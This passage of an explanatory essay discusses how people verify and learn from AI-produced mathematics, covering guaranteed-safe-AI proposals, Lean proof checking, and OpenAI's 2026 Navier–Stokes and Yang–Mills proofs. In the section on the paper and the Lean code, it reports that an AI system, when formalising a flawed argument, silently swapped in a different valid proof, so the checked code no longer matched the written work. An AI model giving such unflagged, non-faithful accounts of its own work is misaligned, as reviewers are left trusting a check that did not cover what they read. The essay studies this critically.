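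The estimate can also be badly wrong. In the small network with inputs x₁ and x₂, the two units are never on together, but each is on for half of all inputs, so an analyst who assumes they are independent will estimate that both are on a quarter of the time. Anyone who notices that one weighted sum is the negative of the other can correct the estimate, but a large network may have relationships that nobody has noticed.

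In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the same organisation compared methods of estimating how often small language models produce particular rare tokens. One method fitted a probability distribution to values inside the model and extended it to events too rare to observe. Another searched for inputs that make the rare token likely, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. Both gave better estimates than ordinary random sampling, but the search, a targeted form of testing, did better than the calculation from internal values, even in these small models.

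### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and many colleagues proposed extending proof-like guarantees to powerful AI systems. They argued that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as the high safety standards required of power stations and other equally critical systems. Above a certain level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe, instead of leaving others to show that it is dangerous.

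The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. For a drone avoiding another aircraft, the world model would cover the movement of both aircraft and the errors of the sensors, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision to one in a billion per hour of flight. The guarantee can thus limit the probability of an accident without ruling out every accident.

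Andrew Dickson and other critics object that this cannot work for the most serious dangers, because nobody can state mathematically what counts as harm in the physical world. An aircraft collision can be defined by the distance between two planes, but no such formula separates a harmful molecule from a harmless one, since the difference depends on what the molecule does inside a human body. Harm from a language model's advice is even harder to define, because it depends on what people do with the advice. Even a valid proof could be useless if it were based on a poor world model.

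One reply is that developers can often specify a condition that prevents harm without defining harm. In 2017 the driving-technology company Mobileye published rules of this kind for driverless cars. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, one behind the other. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. The rear car travels 10 metres before it reacts and, braking at 5 metres per second squared, another 40 before it stops. A gap of more than 25 metres therefore prevents a collision. This guarantee depends on the brakes and the road. On ice, the rear car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It would then take 100 metres to stop once it began braking, instead of 40, and the guarantee would fail.

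Defenders such as Nora Ammann also argue that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can include its own uncertainty, and people can restrict a system to tasks they know how to model. The argument is convincing for drones, cars and power grids, where the system controls a few physical quantities, but less so for general-purpose assistants, which are useful because people can ask them to do many different things. Some defenders expect AI systems to write the world models and proofs. A computer could check the proofs, but people would still have to judge whether the world model was accurate.

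A British government agency, ARIA, committed £59 million to a research programme of this kind, directed by Dalrymple. The work is still far from applying to the most capable systems. The largest network listed in the 2026 competition had 138 million weights, whereas large language models have many billions. The questions about that network concerned small changes to photographs, which people can specify exactly because they involve only pixels.

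## The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs of 2026

By autumn 2026 AI systems were writing long mathematical proofs, though not proofs about safety. On 8 September OpenAI published one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. On 26 October it announced another about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. Computers checked both proofs, but very few people could follow either. Mathematicians had faced a milder form of this problem fifty years earlier.

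### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers one with the fewest countries. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours, because someone could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken found more than 1,800 arrangements of countries that it could not contain, for similar but much longer reasons. They also showed that it would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, so no map needs five colours. A computer spent over a thousand hours checking the arrangements, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

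The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, which means a mathematician can read it through and check it. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so people believe it on evidence that the machine and its program work, much as they believe the result of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have better evidence about computers than the Martians had about Simon.

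Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a computer extends people's ability to check, as pencil and paper do. People also make mistakes in proofs that they can survey. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the error in it eleven years later. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko's point still applies to how people know that they have one, because anyone who relies on a checker needs evidence that it works.

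In 2005 Georges Gonthier greatly reduced how much people had to take on trust. He started from a newer proof of the four-colour theorem, with 633 arrangements, and wrote all of it, including the computer's part, in Coq, a language with a built-in program for checking proofs. Readers then had to trust Coq, which many people had already used for other proofs, instead of a program written specially for this theorem.

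### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI used Lean, a more recent language of the same kind. Mathematicians call the translation of a statement or proof into such a language *formalisation*, or *autoformalisation* when an AI system does it.

To prove in Lean that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a user types the statement and then a proof, usually with the help of small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean assembles these into a complete proof in which every inference is explicit. A proof by induction must contain a proof for n = 1 and a method for turning any proof for k into a proof for k + 1. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks both parts against fixed rules and rejects the proof if either has the wrong form. It applies the same rules wherever the proof came from, so even if a neural network guesses blindly, the kernel will reject a wrong guess. If Simon wrote his proofs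 in Lean, the Martians could check them this way instead of trusting him.

They would still have to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and a few axioms. The kernel is only a few thousand lines long, and people have written independent versions that can recheck a proof. Lean lets users skip a step with the word "sorry", so reviewers confirm that a finished proof contains no such gaps and no extra axioms. Tymoczko could fairly say that this trust is empirical. But every proof relies on the same kernel, so each new use adds to the evidence about it.

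Somebody must also read the final statement and every definition it depends on, though not the proof, because the kernel cannot detect that a user meant something else. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem in Lean. Mathematicians find this convenient, but a reader who doesn't know the convention could misunderstand a statement that involves division.

A company's announcement that Lean has accepted its proof therefore raises three separate questions: whether the formal proof is valid, whether it proves the theorem the company announced, and whether anyone knows why the theorem is true. A computer can answer the first, apart from the small risks just described, but people have to answer the other two.

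### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid that cannot be compressed are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's resistance to flow) and f any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u arises because moving fluid carries its own velocity along, which can concentrate fast motion in a small region. The term νΔu smooths out differences in speed.

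A simpler equation shows how these effects compete. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1. Mathematicians call this *blow-up*. If friction reduces the rate to x² − 3x, a quantity that starts at 1 shrinks towards 0, but one that starts at 4 still blows up. For fluids in three dimensions, nobody knew whether viscosity always prevents blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

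The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem gives four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it. According to statements A and B, a fluid that starts smoothly, with no outside force acting on it, stays smooth for ever. According to C and D, there is a smooth starting motion and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth for ever. A and C concern fluid that fills all of space, and B and D concern motion that repeats periodically in space. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out "like spaghetti". Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

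Blow-up is easy to produce if the force can be infinite. One could choose any flow that blows up, put it into the equations, and solve for the force f that would cause it. Normally this force would blow up as well, but in OpenAI's vortex the other terms become enormous and cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

Statements A and C can both be true, because A allows no outside force. The result solves the prize problem as the institute posed it, but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Someone who read only that fluids can "blow up" would probably think OpenAI had settled this question too.

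### 10,000 agents and a 166-page paper

OpenAI says that it began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that other people had solved two Millennium problems. It ran many copies of an unreleased model, called *agents*, which could exchange messages, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups of agents tried different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and found a solution that blows up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also sometimes used its programming system, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others.

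The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started, and had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took a further 17 hours to produce the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of the solution at $6–10 million, based on the company's public prices. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work, to formalise the proof by hand. This is only a rough guess, but it shows why nobody formalised proofs of this length before AI systems could.

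OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, which the company denies.

Mathematicians generally accept the result. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the consensus about the proof's correctness is based on the Lean code, which compiled as expected. He and others were much less satisfied with the 166-page paper, which he said was not written for humans and did not show which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Both made their comments in September, two weeks after publication.

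Buckmaster explained that they had hoped to understand better how the equations break down. Engineers already use the equations every day, and this understanding could provide tools for modelling turbulence. Knowing only that blow-up is possible does not provide those tools. In a joint declaration on 11 September, Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had similarly described solving problems as a means to understanding, and warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the subject.

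The picture of the stretching vortex is the start of an explanation, since it shows what the fluid does. It does not show why the large terms can be made to cancel, or whether they would still cancel if the vortex had a different shape. The public description leaves out most of the mechanistic knowledge a mathematician would want.

### The paper and the Lean code

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean code differs from the Navier–Stokes paper. The computer has therefore not checked the paper, which could contain errors even though the Lean proof is valid.

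They begin with a deliberately bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

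A tutor might also have corrected the mistake, but would normally mention it. Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how people judge success. The AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the statement, and nobody checks whether the code still follows the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another one.

Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Given such a function F with an average of zero, the lemma supplies another function, written N⁻¹F, whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. It also limits how large the new function and its derivatives can be:

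- in the paper, the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F are at most a constant times the first m + 4 derivatives of F;
- in the Lean code, they are at most a constant times the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The extra derivatives are needed because F is a sum of waves, and computing N⁻¹F requires dividing the size of each wave by a number that may be close to zero. For a wave that repeats k₁ times in one direction and k₂ times in the other, this number is proportional to (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. When k₁ is 5 and k₂ is −2, that expression is about 0.07, and dividing by it makes the wave about 14 times larger. In the worst cases, a wave of frequency k grows by a factor proportional to k.

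The smoother F is, the faster its waves shrink as their frequency rises. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, then after dividing and taking m derivatives, each wave with frequency near k contributes at most about 1/k³. The number of these waves is proportional to k, so together they contribute at most about 1/k², and the sum of 1/k² over all k is finite. With one derivative fewer, the total would be the sum of 1/k, which is infinite, so this argument needs four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate, with 1/k⁴ in place of 1/k³, which requires a fifth.

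The Lean result is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about F. This does not affect the final theorem, since the functions it uses are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. But nobody has used Lean to check the bound printed in the paper, so a mathematician who wanted to use that bound elsewhere would have to check it in the ordinary way.

The second example comes from a later part of the proof. Establishing statement C requires showing that one solution blows up and that no other, smooth solution has the same starting motion and force. The paper rules out such a smooth solution using a bound on an integral that involves the pressure. The Lean code contains a different bound, proved by a different method that avoids a theorem the paper cites from a textbook. The two bounds are hard to compare, and the Lean version is not simply weaker here.

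Bastounis and colleagues found these discrepancies partly by asking GPT-6 Astra to look for them, and then checked the details themselves. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If so, the proof that the company published for people to read is different from the one it published for the computer to check.

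### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They claim that this is harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

Suppose a textbook gives an equation containing a number n and some unknowns, defines n* as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers from 0 up, and sets r = 1/(n* + 1). It then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r is defined only if n* exists. For x + y = n it does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A translator who uses Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set will not notice this, because the function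 returns 0 when the set is empty. Then r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

A translator who must always translate the remark faithfully or reject it as meaningless would have to decide whether n* exists, whatever equation the textbook contains. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for all equations, even with a device that solves the halting problem. They can make the task harder without limit by making the definition more complicated.

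The theorem looks sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about practice than the paper's abstract suggests. No program can decide every mathematical statement either, yet mathematicians still prove theorems, because they need to settle only the statements they are working on. A translator can also answer "I don't know", which the theorem does not allow. More importantly, a translator can usually translate a sentence without knowing whether the thing it mentions exists. Translating "the present king of France is bald" into Italian doesn't require finding out whether France has a king. In Lean, the translator could write "if there is a smallest such n, then …", so the reader can see that the existence of n remains in question. Bastounis and colleagues might object that this changes the author's meaning, since the textbook asserts that n* exists. But the change is visible, and the author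 can then supply the missing proof.

The discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because OpenAI's system only had to produce a valid proof of the final theorem, not because of undecidable equations. The practical worry of Bastounis and colleagues is better supported by a project from the spring of 2026, in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, who examined that book, could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

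An error in a statement is much worse than a change in the argument, because a valid proof of the wrong statement does not prove the intended one. For Navier–Stokes, people had to compare one final statement and its definitions with a prize problem that experts had already written out carefully, whereas checking 26 textbooks requires thousands of such comparisons.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

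In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that physicists later used to describe the force that holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* ("Yang–Mills theory in simple words"), explains that the theory is difficult because gluons, which carry the force between quarks, respond to that force themselves and so also act on one another. Light, by contrast, carries the electromagnetic force but has no electric charge, so two beams pass through each other almost undisturbed.

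Physicists have excellent empirical knowledge of the theory, since its predictions match experiments very closely. They also know how to calculate with it. One method replaces space and time with a finite grid of points inside a box, where every quantity is well defined. The real theory is supposed to be the limit as the grid spacing shrinks to zero and the box grows to infinite size. Nobody had proved that this limit exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

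The Millennium problem is to prove that such a theory exists and has a *mass gap*, which means that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. To exist in this technical sense, the theory must satisfy a list of axioms that mathematicians expect of any quantum field theory. In *Formalization of QFT* (March 2026), Douglas, Hoback and colleagues used Lean to check that a much simpler theory in four dimensions, in which particles do not interact, satisfies one version of these axioms.

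### The committee's checks

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory and of some related theories with quarks. The announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September and the completed Lean version to 16 October. The company did not publish either at first, but gave both to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians: Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and, as chair, the Nobel laureate David Gross.

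On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement in the Lean code were standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the written treatment. A week later they said they were satisfied with the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without quarks, and released its Lean code.

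Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the code is about a million lines long and the written proof 1,147 pages. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Nobody has to understand a proof to compare its final statement with the announced theorem, so this admission is less damaging than it sounds. But it means the committee was vouching for the theorem and not for the explanation.

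Even this comparison took expert work. In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

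They did not say in the statement exactly what had been missing, but the earlier work on the simpler theory shows how such a gap can arise. If a theorem requires only that some four-dimensional theory satisfy the axioms, a theory of particles that never interact is enough to prove it. The formal statement must also tie the theory to the Yang–Mills equations, and someone who knows the physics has to judge whether it does. Lean would still have accepted the code if OpenAI had published it with its original test.

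The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. According to Mint, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s.

Many people had objected to the secrecy, including a group of mathematicians OpenAI had chosen to advise it on releasing results. The committee still defended a short delay for checking, but conceded that the physics community should set any such policy. On 25 November it released everything it still held, including the written proof, and marked each item as unassessed.

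### Is this half of the prize problem?

When OpenAI announced the result, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained that nobody could tell what the company meant by "existence". Once he could read the Lean code, he argued that the result falls short of even the first half of the Millennium problem. The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Witten, explicitly excludes proofs of "weak existence" by compactness unless they also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms.

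A compactness argument shows that a limit exists without identifying it. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., every number lies between −1 and 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that some selection of the numbers approaches a limit. The limit is 1 for one selection and −1 for another. Similarly, as the box around the grid grows, different sequences of boxes might lead to different theories. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper acknowledges that it proves neither that the limit is unique nor that it has a mass gap.

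Nobody disputes that Lean accepted the proof. Woit questions how the theorem relates to the prize problem, and on the wording he has a strong case. The official exception requires more than a bare limit, and OpenAI has not proved the mass gap or, in his view, anything comparable. Jaffe co-wrote the exclusion and is on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", so people who know the official wording well still think highly of the result. These judgements are compatible, because a construction can be a major advance on earlier work without counting as half of the prize problem.

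Woit is more scathing about the related claims. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles. Woit points out that this theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles mass in the Standard Model. When the committee released this material, it had published only incomplete assessments of it.

On 1 December Antipov reported that several questions about the construction were still open, that the mass gap remained unproved and that nobody had won the prize. Witten guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", because it would have no equivalent of Balaban's work to build on. He also doubts that the existence proof will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions are accurate, but they lack an explanation of why quarks stay bound together. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist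 at the University of the Witwatersrand, told reporters that the proof offered certainty without clarity.

The committee has since offered to look at other work on the problem and has received several submissions. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman also say they have an existence proof for four dimensions. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* describes it as tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Without a formal version, a proof this long is nearly worthless to other mathematicians, because they can neither survey it nor have a computer check it.

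### Can understanding come later?

People may still learn a good deal from both proofs. They have the full text, which Simon did not give the Martians, and they can ask AI systems to explain it. Woit noted that other groups were using AI agents to derive written accounts from the Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. When OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts in October, it promised better citations and exposition in future, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

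The four-colour theorem is a reason for caution. Twenty years of work cut the list of arrangements from more than 1,800 to 633, but a computer still had to check them. Mathematicians understand the strategy well and can explain why a colour is always available for a country with three neighbours. For the harder arrangements, they know little more than that each one passed the check. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs may contain a few powerful ideas and much routine work, or they may consist of many separate estimates that happen to fit together.

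An experiment with chess players gives some direct evidence that people can learn from a system that explains nothing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported trying to extract ideas from it that human players did not already have. They looked for patterns in the internal values of AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn from examples of it and then choose better moves in new positions. They also checked that the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

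Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved far more than others.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so the players were learning to predict the program. The experiment did not show whether they kept the ideas or won more games with them.

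The new puzzles resemble the variations that separate a pupil who understands a reason from one who has memorised it. The grandmasters could not have solved them by remembering moves. But they only had to choose a move, and a player can choose well without being able to explain why the move is good. At least part of what they gained was procedural knowledge.

Mathematicians who want to learn from the 2026 proofs face a harder task than Schut and colleagues, who could produce as many example positions as they liked and mark every answer immediately. A proof of a single theorem does not come with graded exercises, and someone would first have to work out which steps are worth teaching. For Navier–Stokes, they would also have to choose between the argument in the paper, which people can read but no computer has checked, and the one in the Lean code.
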